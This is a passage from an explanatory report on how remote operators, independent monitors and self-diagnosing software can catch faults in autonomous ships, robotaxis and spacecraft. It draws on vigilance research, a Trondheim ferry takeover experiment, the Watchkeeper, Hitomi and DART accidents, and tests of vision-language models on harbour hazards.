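People outside the company can detect some of these errors by watching what the machine does. They don't need access to its software, and a fault on board can't corrupt their records.

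| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shore radar | A ship in the wrong place or on a dangerous course, even if its own navigation system shows nothing wrong | Faults that don't yet affect its movement, such as a worn bearing, and anything beyond the radar's range |
| Ship tracking by radio | A sudden stop, a strange route or a lost signal | A wrong position, if the ship broadcasts the same error that its navigation system has made |
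| Other road users' cameras | Visible violations, such as running a red light | The cause, and any violation that nobody films |
| Inspection in port | Wear, leaks, corrosion and sensors that have drifted | Intermittent faults and software errors that occur only in particular traffic |

Most ship tracking relies on the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so even a map made by someone else shows the ship's own report. If the receiver is wrong by two miles, the map will be too. A radar operator ashore can compare the broadcast position with the radar echo and warn the remote operations centre while there is still time to change course.

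Inspection in port can reveal silent faults before the next voyage. A technician can compare a temperature sensor with a calibrated thermometer and find that it has been reading ten degrees low for months. The company can then check other ships with the same sensor for the same fault.

Outside evidence of how robotaxis behave depends on who is filming. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders. If a city has no such cameras, a lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that its robotaxis behave well.

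Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how anyone can be confident that a fault is fixed when a company has already announced fixes that didn't work. He suggests that school districts consider fitting cameras to their buses before robotaxis arrive, and that cities plan how to collect reports of misbehaviour. He also suggests that states consider something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or avoid certain conditions.

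### Independent reviewers

The standard UL 4600 addresses Koopman's other concern, whether a company has good grounds for calling its vehicles safe. Its current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and now includes driverless trucks. It calls for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard does not cover how well a person supervises the driving, so a company that relies on continuous human supervision has to justify that part in another way.

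UL 4600 is much less specific than ASTM about equipment. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that UL 4600 doesn't prescribe any technology or design. The standard requires an independent assessor to audit the safety case, but the assessor can work for the company that is developing the system, and the company doesn't have to publish the case. A company could therefore conform without fitting a separate monitor, if it could justify the omission, and without showing the public its reasons.

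European shipping authorities have a tool that rewards independent safeguards more directly. According to Rajabally and Wylie, DNV developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency because nobody can reliably estimate how often new software will fail. The assessor identifies the worst foreseeable result of each unsafe action, such as a collision or flooding, then rates the risk by how severe that result is and how effective the independent measures against it are, without estimating likelihood. A designer worried that navigation software will run a ship aground can lower the rating by adding a depth alarm that doesn't use that software, but not by promising that the software will rarely be wrong.

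## Can a person at a distance notice that something is wrong?

A depth alarm prevents a grounding only if someone or something responds to it. Under the MASS Code, that will often be a remote operator who may have spent hours watching uneventful screens. Continuous supervision depends on this person noticing the problem, understanding it and taking control in time. The robotaxi companies doubt that people can do this well, and psychologists have studied the question since the 1940s.

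### Attention in long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory using a blank clock face whose pointer moved one small step every second. Every few minutes the pointer took a double step, and volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. In his 1948 results, volunteers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

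Later experiments found the same decline many times but led to a different explanation. People who do tasks like Mackworth's describe them as hard and stressful, even though they look like tests of boredom. The decline also tends to be steeper when people have to compare a signal with something they remember than when they can see both. An operator who has to remember the oil temperature from an hour ago therefore has a harder job than one who can see it on a graph.

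Mackworth's percentages don't predict how often a remote operator will miss a failing pump. A double step was over in a second, while a pump may take hours to fail and give the operator many chances to notice. But Mackworth's volunteers knew that another signal would come within minutes, whereas an operator may go weeks without one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people with the work they are least suited to. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever parts they couldn't work out how to program. The operator usually still has to watch the automation, which people do badly for the reasons Mackworth found, and take over when it fails.

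To take over, an operator needs up-to-date knowledge of the machine and skills that fade without use. An engineer who adjusts an engine's cooling by hand all day learns how that engine is behaving by doing so, while someone who has only watched has to work it out after the alarm sounds. The failures that reach the operator are also likely to be unusual, since the software handles the rest. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

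Later research supports much of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially once it moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. A ship that steers itself is well past that point, because it also carries out the actions it chooses.

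Lack of practice may not weaken all skills equally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A remote operator's job consists mainly of tasks like these, which depend on situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

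### One ferry or three

Early trials with remote ship operators were small. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes six participants who monitored and controlled simulated cargo ships, using a prototype added to a full ship's bridge system. The operators' perceptual limits remained a prominent problem, even though the designers had built the system from components they assumed to be reliable. A trial with six participants can show that a problem exists but can't measure how common it is.

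Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation models on the bridge* that most operations centres still assign one operator to one vessel. They know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. They cite a controlled experiment on the effect of adding vessels, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024).

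In that experiment, 32 people supervised simulated vessels and each had to intervene twice. The automation detected the first danger and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. The team varied the participants' background (navigator or gamer), how long they had been watching (five or 30 minutes), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds) and whether they had a decision support system. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time to act and without decision support.

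*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives much more detail, using data that evidently come from the same experiment. Participants watched a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry detected an approaching boat and stopped to let it pass, as its designers intended. But it had stopped in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the operator took over.

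The share of people who took over before the collision depended heavily on the conditions:

| Operator's task | 20 seconds, with a warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten boats | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | 75% | 0% | 100% |

If the four combinations of time and warning are weighted equally, 31% of takeovers came too late with three ferries and 6% with one. Removing the warning raised the share of late takeovers by as much as adding two ferries did, from 6% to 31%.

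These percentages are much less precise than they look, because with 32 participants and eight combinations of conditions, each comes from a handful of attempts. If the 0% represents four people who all failed, the true success rate could still be around 50%. People with three ferries also had to follow heavier traffic, so some of the harm may come from the 15 boats. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a busier operator takes over later, but it doesn't isolate the effect of each extra vessel.

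Taking over before a collision is also a low standard. Cheng and colleagues checked whether operators took control while each boat was still farther from the ferry than the two vessels' combined length, about 15 metres. With 60 seconds available, everyone took over before a collision, but only 69% met this stricter standard. With 20 seconds, about 20% met it.

Contrary to expectations, navigators and gamers performed almost identically, and watching for 30 minutes rather than five had no clear effect on how quickly people took over, although it did make them more bored. People kept clear of both boats slightly more often after the longer watch, probably by chance. Half an hour in a new simulator is also a poor test of how people perform in the eighth hour of a familiar shift.

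The published paper and its preprint differ on these two points. In the preprint, which has the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that gamers did better in some combinations of conditions and that a longer watch affected performance when time was short. In the published abstract, neither group excelled and the longer watch had only minor effects. The findings on number of vessels, time and decision support appear in both versions, so they deserve more confidence.

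### Six ships at ten minutes an hour

About a decade earlier, the European research project MUNIN had proposed that one person supervise six unmanned cargo ships and give each about ten minutes of attention an hour. The ships would sail themselves across the open ocean, and the operator would rarely need to control one.

Six ships at ten minutes each fill the whole hour, so the plan leaves no extra time for a ship that needs longer. If the operator watches each ship for ten minutes without a break, every ship goes unwatched for the other 50. When a fault starts at a random moment and triggers no alarm, the operator would take about 21 minutes on average, and up to 50, to look at that ship. If the operator instead spends one minute on each ship in turn, the longest wait falls to five minutes, but they have to switch ships 60 times an hour and remember the state of each one.

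A 50-minute wait may be acceptable for a slowly wearing bearing, but it is far too long when two ships will meet in ten minutes. For anything urgent, the proposal therefore relies on alarms to alert the operator to the right ship.

The operator of a small ferry in a busy canal has seconds to act, while the operator of a cargo ship in mid-ocean usually has much longer, so the Trondheim experiment doesn't refute the proposal. But it undermines the calculation's assumption that attention divides into equal portions. An operator who turns to a ship after 50 minutes needs time to understand its situation before they can supervise it. MUNIN's own trials, with four master mariners and a ship's engineer, also found gaps in the design that made it harder to stay aware of what the ships were doing.

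### The Watchkeeper accident

On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed British military surveillance aircraft flown from a ground control station, crashed into a tree near a school in Wales. It was one of five wrecked out of a fleet of 54, according to the Forces News article *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, uses the official investigation to reconstruct what the crew saw and believed, and draws lessons for ships.

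Five people were in the control station: two pilots, an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the log. The first pilot monitored the aircraft's systems while the second watched the video from its camera. Gusts of up to 15 knots were blowing across the runway, so the first pilot decided to land early and told the second that they did not intend to abort the landing manually.

The aircraft landed itself while the crew monitored each stage. Just before touchdown, the second pilot turned the camera to face backwards, which is the normal way to protect it from debris. The aircraft then drifted to the right. The second pilot first called the drift as left, possibly because the view was now reversed, but soon corrected the call. Air traffic control reported that the aircraft had touched down farther along the runway than planned. Everything the crew saw and heard suggested a slightly untidy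 landing, and aircraft had drifted on that runway before.

But the automatic landing system had not sensed the ground. When the time limit for detecting it ran out, the system aborted the landing and started to climb for another attempt. An alert appeared on the first pilot's display, but it was not prominent and nobody noticed it. The crew were watching the video, in which the grass looked stationary, and concluded that the aircraft had stopped beside the runway.

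Four seconds after the automatic abort, the first pilot tried to abort manually, but the aircraft didn't respond because it was already aborting. (Lynch and colleagues give four seconds in their timeline but two in one passage.) Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft was 40 feet up and glided across a road into the tree.

The crew noticed the drift, said so and acted within nine seconds of seeing the aircraft leave the runway. But they had lost track of what the automation was doing, which psychologists call a mode error. The altitude, climb rate and flight mode on the display would all have shown them that the aircraft was flying. Having five people in the room didn't help much, because all of them believed from the video that it was on the ground.

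The case shows that more evidence doesn't always make supervision safer. The video was a second source, separate from the landing system's reports, and it misled the crew while the alert was correct. The camera's designers had intended it for reconnaissance, not for judging landings. A second source is useful only if operators know what it can and can't show.

Lynch and colleagues inferred the crew's beliefs from the accident report with the help of four experts, so their account of those beliefs is an interpretation. Three of the five researchers also had posts at Thales UK, part of the group that sold the aircraft. The researchers nevertheless repeat the official finding that the display contributed to the accident.

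### Why most alarms can be false

Making alerts louder and harder to miss works only if most of them are worth the interruption. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000. The alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in only 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. There are also 99,900 normal hours, which produce 999 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

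$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

An operator who assumed every alarm was false would be right about ten times out of eleven. A remote operator can't walk to the pump and check, so they may reasonably learn to acknowledge the alarm and carry on.

Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of normal hours would raise it to about 50%. Without that cut in false alarms, a more reliable machine makes the problem worse. If the fault occurred once in 10,000 hours, only 1% of alarms would be real. The operator of a more reliable machine therefore has less reason to believe its alarms, which is another irony of the kind Bainbridge described.

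Designers can also require two alarms to agree. If each has the same accuracy and they err independently, about 91% of joint alarms are real, and the share of missed faults rises only from 1% to 2%. But most of the gain disappears if both alarms read the same sensor.

False alarms also add up across a fleet. A ship with 100 alarms like the first one would produce about one false alarm an hour, so an operator with six such ships would get one about every ten minutes. The MASS Code's preference for one alert per situation should reduce the number of alerts, but the Code does not limit how many of them may be false.

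### Remedies and their measured effects

A timely warning is the remedy with the best evidence from remote ship operation. When people supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over, a warning raised the share who did so in time from none to 75%. But the experiment tested warnings of real dangers on people who had not first sat through hundreds of false ones, so the benefit in actual operation would probably be smaller.

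The design of the display also matters, though the evidence is less direct. Lynch and colleagues cite one study in which adding video and sound to an operator's display improved performance on several tasks, including avoiding collisions and responding to alarms. The same research found a high risk of mode errors when operators were distracted, and found that a rear camera view could distract them. Lynch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which virtual reality and 3D displays helped people detect collisions. For the Watchkeeper, they suggest a more prominent alert with a sound, and perhaps switching off the video during landing. Both suggestions are sensible, but nobody has shown that either would have changed the pilot's decision in those six seconds.

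Some researchers also want the display to explain the software's reasoning. A ship might show which collision rule it is applying, how close it expects to pass another vessel and which alternatives it considered. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. It is meant to reduce mental effort and speed up takeovers, but the proposal is not evidence that it would do either. An operator with 20 seconds to act may not have time to read an explanation. Explanations seem more useful before an emergency, when they could help the operator keep track of what the ship is about to do.

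Handover procedures can give operators more time. In the Trondheim experiment, nobody who had 60 seconds took over too late, regardless of the number of ferries or whether there was a warning. No other change the team tested helped as much. Christensen and colleagues try to gain this time by having the vessel act cautiously as soon as it raises an alert. Their software chooses a short manoeuvre from an approved list or holds position, and the operator can override it immediately with a joystick. A harbour test with a single vessel showed that the parts work together, but not that operators take over more successfully.

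The time operators need depends on the vessel. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on inland vessels which suggests that operators need more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, experts' estimates for merchant ships run to minutes and vary widely, partly because they include the time it takes to walk to the controls. A pause long enough for a harbour ferry may therefore be far too short for a tanker.

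Good laboratory evidence supports shorter watches. When Mackworth let volunteers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed close to its starting level. The Trondheim results give less reason to expect a large benefit, but they compare five minutes with 30, and no operations centre would run five-minute watches. Comparing two hours with eight would be more relevant. But shorter watches also mean more handovers, and each new operator has to learn the state of every ship and may miss something the last one had half-noticed.

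Practice is important, but there is too little evidence on it. Seamanship may still help, even though gamers and navigators scored similarly. Both groups practised on the simulator first, the ferry was small and slow, and a study of 32 people could easily miss a moderate difference. A navigator's experience might help much more on a large ship, which has to start turning long before the danger is close. Bainbridge also worried about what happens to skill over months of watching, which an experiment that compares two groups once can't measure. Regular simulator sessions are a reasonable precaution, particularly for rare events such as a landing that the automation aborts, and they should include diagnosing the fault as well as steering.

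### A trial that could settle the number

A better experiment would give working remote operators one, three, six or 12 ships and keep the traffic around each ship the same, so that adding ships doesn't change how hard each one is to supervise. Watches would last as long as real ones. Operators would face the false alarms of a real system and faults that trigger no alarm. The researchers would record whether operators noticed each fault, identified it correctly and acted before the automation's deadline, and how often they interfered with a ship that was working properly.

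The number of faults determines how much the trial can prove. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than 1% of faults, they would have to catch 299 in a row. For a limit of 5%, they would have to catch 59. With one fault in each eight-hour watch, the stricter test takes 299 watches for each number of ships, or 1,196 for all four. Forty operators could finish that in about 30 watches each, but repeated watches by the same person provide less evidence than watches by different people, so a careful team would plan for more.

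But a fault in every watch would keep operators unrealistically alert. If faults came once in 1,000 hours, as in the alarm example, observing 299 of them would take about 34 years of continuous watching for each number of ships tested. Airport security partly solves this problem by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see during normal work. An operations centre could similarly feed an occasional simulated fault to an operator's display while a colleague watches the real data and can step in. Several companies running such tests for a year could collect hundreds of results under nearly real conditions.

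The trial would give a different limit for each kind of work. One person might manage six ships in mid-ocean and only one in a harbour, so an operations centre would have to add staff as its ships approached land.

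## Can the machine detect its own faults?

However many ships one person supervises, they will rely on each ship to detect most of its own faults. Robotaxi companies rely on their cars in the same way, because staff look at a car only when it sends a request. The designers of a ship like Defiant also rely on fault detection, because the ship's software can start a spare generator only after detecting that another has failed. Engineers have good methods for detecting faults in pumps, engines and sensors, but some faults leave no trace in the data, and the methods work less well on software that has learned from examples.

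### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A fixed alarm limit does not adjust to what the machine is doing. Suppose an engine's cooling water should be at 80°C at full load and 70°C at half load, and the alarm sounds at 90°C. If the water is at 78°C at half load, something is wrong, but the alarm does not sound.

Model-based fault detection would catch this. Software uses a model of the engine to predict the temperature from the load, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual:

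$$r = y - \hat{y}$$

Here $y$ is the reading, 78°C, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, 70°C, so the residual is 8 degrees. The software raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold in either direction.

Detecting a fault only establishes that something is wrong. A remote operator also needs to know where the fault is, which engineers call isolating it, and how big it is. One residual rarely shows the location, but several together can. In this invented example, software makes three comparisons for a cooling pump:

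| Fault | Flow, given pump speed | Water temperature, given measured flow and engine load | Motor current, given pump speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked intake | Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal |
| Flow sensor reads low | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal |
| Worn pump bearing | Normal | Normal | Abnormal |
| Temperature sensor has drifted | Normal | Abnormal | Normal |

A blocked intake leaves the temperature comparison normal because the water is as warm as expected at that low flow. Dirt in the heat exchanger would produce the same pattern as a drifting temperature sensor, so the software would need another measurement to tell them apart. The size of the fault determines its urgency. If the flow sensor reads 2% low, a technician can recalibrate it in port, but a pump that has lost half its flow needs attention immediately.

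### A one-degree fault in half a degree of noise

Residuals are never exactly zero, even in a healthy machine, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Suppose the noise in a temperature residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If engineers set the alarm at three standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees, a healthy machine will trigger it on 0.27% of readings, or about ten times an hour at one reading a second.

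Now a fault raises the temperature by 1.0 degree. The residual passes 1.5 only when noise adds at least another half degree, which happens in about 16% of readings, so a single reading misses the fault about 84% of the time. One of the next few readings will probably trigger the alarm, but that alarm will look just like the ten false ones.

Averaging helps because random noise partly cancels out while the fault stays the same. The average of nine readings has a standard deviation of

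$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.17$$

so an alarm at three standard deviations now sounds at 0.5 degrees. The fault is twice that size, and the average detects it 99.9% of the time. False alarms also fall to about one an hour, because the software makes only 400 comparisons instead of 3,600.

The price is delay, since nine readings take nine seconds to collect. Smaller faults take much longer. To detect a fault of size $f$ this reliably in noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the software needs

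$$n = \left(\frac{6\sigma}{f}\right)^2$$

readings. A fault of 0.5 degrees takes 36 seconds and a fault of 0.1 degrees takes 15 minutes. That hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks. But a car at 10 metres per second travels 90 metres in nine seconds, so its software can't wait for nine readings a second apart before it brakes.

The calculation also assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, but at sea one long wave can push several readings the same way. If the correlation between every pair of the nine readings is 0.2, and the engineers raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, the chance of detecting the one-degree fault falls to 76%.

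### Faults that leave no residual

Averaging can't reveal a fault that shifts the prediction as much as the reading. Let $x$ be the true temperature, and ignore noise. If a fault adds $f$ to the reading and $g$ to the prediction, then

$$r = (x + f) - (x + g) = f - g$$

When $f$ and $g$ are equal, the residual is zero regardless of the fault's size, and so is the average of any number of such residuals.

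Software can miss a slowly developing sensor fault if it keeps updating its baseline for normal readings. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.01 degrees a day, and the software predicts each day's reading from the average of the previous seven. The prediction drifts too, about four days behind, so the residual (the difference between the reading and the prediction) stays at 0.04 degrees. After 100 days the sensor is wrong by one degree, but the residual is no bigger than it was in the second week.

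Software can't detect a fault if a healthy machine could have produced exactly the same readings. Better software can't overcome this limit, but an additional measurement that the fault doesn't affect can. For example, a satellite's gyroscope, which measures rotation, might wrongly add 20 degrees an hour to its readings. When the satellite isn't turning, the faulty gyroscope gives the same reading as a perfect one would if the satellite were turning at 20 degrees an hour. To tell the two apart, the software needs to compare the satellite's orientation with something outside it, such as the stars or the Sun.

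### Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost its X-ray telescope satellite Hitomi to an error of this kind on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations.

Hitomi's gyroscopes responded quickly but had a small constant error, called a bias, which would add up over time. A star tracker, which determines orientation from a picture of the stars, was slower but more accurate. The software used it to estimate the bias, then subtracted that estimate from the gyroscope reading. If $\omega$ is the true rotation, $b$ the true bias and $\hat{b}$ the estimated bias, the software calculated the rotation as

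$$\hat{\omega} = \omega + b - \hat{b}$$

The software tried to hold the satellite still by adjusting a set of spinning wheels until $\hat{\omega}$ was zero. But if the estimated bias is wrong, the satellite is still turning at a rate of $\hat{b} - b$ when $\hat{\omega}$ is zero.

The satellite finished a planned turn at about 03:22 Japanese time. The estimated bias was too high afterwards, as engineers expected, and data from the star tracker should have corrected it. JAXA concluded that the correction didn't happen and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was still, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the wheels to counter that rotation, which set the satellite turning. From then on, the calculated rotation could be zero while the satellite turned at about 21.7 degrees an hour.

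The star tracker could have revealed the mistake. At that rate, the satellite's calculated orientation was off by a degree in less than three minutes. But the software treated any difference of more than one degree as a fault in the star tracker, so it rejected the star tracker's data even though the fault was in another instrument.

Hitomi also carried Sun sensors, but its control software did not use them to determine orientation. JAXA estimates that the trouble began at about 04:10. At the rate it was turning, the satellite would have rotated about 36 degrees by its next contact with a ground station, at 05:49, which even a coarse Sun sensor could have detected.

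The telemetry contained some evidence of the problem. During three contacts between 05:49 and 10:04, it showed that the satellite's orientation was abnormal, some parts were hotter or colder than expected, and the solar panels were producing less power than they should in sunlight. Communications and data handling looked normal throughout, so a check that the satellite was transmitting properly would have found nothing wrong.

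Magnetic devices that should have slowed the wheels did not work properly because the satellite was in the wrong orientation, so the wheels kept building up momentum. The software eventually detected a critical situation and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to control the satellite. The thruster settings were wrong, and firing the thrusters probably made the satellite spin faster. At about 10:37, just over half an hour after the last contact, the solar panels and other parts broke off.

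Those thruster settings were a silent fault because they had no effect until the software needed them. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan's Hitomi Observatory* links the loss partly to missing documentation on how staff should create commands for the satellite. JAXA reproduced the faulty thruster response in simulation after the loss. A similar simulation beforehand, using the settings loaded on the satellite, would probably have exposed the fault.

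### DART

NASA's DART spacecraft made the opposite mistake eleven years earlier. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005 to approach an old military communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the first eight hours went as planned, although ground staff noticed anomalies in the navigation system. The staff could not intervene because DART could not receive commands.

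DART's software estimated the craft's position and speed and compared them with measurements from a satellite navigation receiver. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's measurements. But the receiver's speed measurement was consistently wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart reintroduced the error. Left uncorrected, an error of that size adds up to 108 metres in three minutes, which was roughly the time between restarts.

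Hitomi's software rejected the accurate instrument, and DART's software kept returning to the faulty one. In both cases the software detected that two sources disagreed, but its designers had decided in advance which one to trust.

*NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap* quotes the investigation's finding that DART kept firing its thrusters in response to wrong navigation data. It ran out of nitrogen before it could complete the approach, and SpaceDaily's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap* (2006) reports that it then hit MUBLCOM at low speed. DART's collision-avoidance system used the same navigation data, which at the moment of impact put the craft about 130 metres away from MUBLCOM and retreating. A separate range sensor feeding the collision-avoidance system directly might have prevented the accident, for the same reason that runtime assurance works better when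 the monitor has its own sensors.

Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told reporters that DART's failure had no single cause, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*. Some of the causes were human. NASA's summary, quoted by Cowing (2006) in *NASA Finally (Sort of) Releases DART Failure Report*, attributes inadequate design and testing of the navigation system to an inexperienced design team that rejected expert advice. *NASA Releases DART Accident Report Summary* (2006) explains that NASA published only the summary because the full report contains information restricted by arms-export rules. Outsiders therefore can't check the investigators' reasoning in detail.

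### Confidence in learned software

Engineers can predict an engine's temperature from its load, but they can't write an equation that predicts what a camera should see in a busy harbour. For software that has learned to interpret images, they mostly replace the residual with the software's confidence in its answer and the new image's similarity to ones it has handled before.

Confidence is useful only if the software is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the objects it labels as boats with 90% confidence, about 90% should be boats. Engineers can test this by running the software on thousands of labelled images, grouping its answers by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. If only 70% of the answers in the 90% group are right, the software is overconfident. A car that asks for help whenever confidence drops below 90% would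 then ask too rarely.

Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the software always gives 90% confidence, and is right 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night. If a tenth of the test images were taken at night, it is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. A company that used it only at night would find it wrong more often than right, but it would still give 90% confidence, so the confidence figure would not warn anyone of the problem.

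Even perfectly calibrated software can make confident errors. If it makes a million decisions at 99% confidence, 10,000 of them are wrong, and none of those errors would trigger a request for help. Some will be harmless, but others could resemble the 2023 error in which a Cruise robotaxi misclassified a collision and dragged a pedestrian. Low confidence can also be too brief to be useful, as it was in *AutoAgent0*'s simulated encounter with a pedestrian.

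The other substitute is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Software compares each new image with a collection of normal ones and raises an alarm if the nearest match is too different. This works much like a residual with a threshold, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than error. It can therefore raise an alarm over a harmless boat with odd paint, and it may miss a small, dangerous object in a scene that otherwise looks normal.

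### Spotting hazards at sea with vision-language models

Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models on both parts of this problem for a small ferry, detecting that a scene is unusual and working out what it means. These models learn from huge collections of images and text and can describe a picture in words. Such a model might recognise a diver's flag and infer that people are under the water, while ordinary collision-avoidance software would only detect a small floating object to steer around.

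Their alarm for unusual scenes has to be fast, so it does very little reasoning. A model describes each camera image in one sentence, and other software turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The alarm compares this list with those of 1,000 normal images and sounds if even the closest match is too different. The team set the threshold so that about 95% of the normal images would pass.

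The alarm caught all ten unusual scenes in the test, which the team made by editing hazards such as a burning dock, sheets of ice and floating containers into pictures. It also sounded for about 4% of 100 normal images. Catching ten out of ten is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The false alarms are a bigger problem. The system processes an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate would flag 72 to 144 normal images an hour, though many would belong to the same event.

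The one-sentence description is also a weak point. If the model leaves a small flag out of the description, the rest of the system treats the scene as normal. The slower model that interprets the scene might have detected the flag, but it runs only after an alarm.

To test interpretation, the team collected 40 harbour scenes from the ferry's camera, ten for each of four hazards. The diver's flags and people in the water were real, while the team used AI to add the fires and warning signs. Another language model compared each answer with a description written by a person, and scored it from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and suggesting a suitable action. Some of the results were:

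| Model | Average score | Average time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 6 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 16 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 5 seconds |

Faster models therefore lost little accuracy, which matters for a moving boat. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

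The average scores don't show how much results varied by hazard. The worst-scoring quarter of all answers, across every model, included 64% of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. The models handled large, obvious hazards well but often missed small ones, including some where people's lives were at risk. They sometimes mistook a flag or a swimmer for a buoy.

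Some of the failed answers still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without identifying the hazard. An operator who read only the advice might assume the model had understood the scene. The advice would also be useless for deciding which way to steer, because the operator wouldn't know what to keep clear of.

Choosing an action was harder than describing the scene. The software drew up to 15 numbered paths on the image, and the model had to choose one or hold position. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. In 27 of the 40 scenes, GPT-5 with low reasoning, using the majority answer from three attempts, chose an option that at least 60% of the raters accepted. Always holding position would have succeeded in 18 scenes, and always taking the path farthest to the right would have succeeded in 20. The model probably did better than these rules,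 but with only 40 scenes the margins of error overlap.

In ten simulated fire scenes, the model's choices moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, while staying on course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. The model's worst result was 0.9 metres closer and its best was 19.5 metres farther away, so a few good choices account for much of the average.

The system has sensible defaults for some of its own failures. It holds position and notifies the operations centre if the model takes too long to answer or answers in the wrong format. The version that takes three attempts also holds position if they don't produce a majority. But these checks can't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time in the right format. If the model mistakes the same flag for a buoy in all three attempts, the system accepts the wrong answer because the attempts agree.

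In Christensen and colleagues' harbour test on the real ferry, a person triggered the alarm by hand in all five runs, so the test doesn't show that the system can detect a hazard unprompted. The model took about 30 seconds to respond to a diver's flag. At its normal speed of two knots, the ferry would travel 31 metres in that time, about six times its own length. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and leave full testing of the alarm for later.

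### Can a ship tell when it has left its design domain?

The MASS Code says that each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain. IMO also wants an alert when a critical system has left its domain or is about to, which requires the ship to predict its condition as well as measure it. How realistic this is depends on the condition:

| Condition | How the ship could check it | What the check could miss |
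|---|---|---|
| Wind above the limit | An instrument and a written limit | A faulty instrument |
| A failed pump | A residual for flow or temperature | A failure of a spare pump that isn't running |
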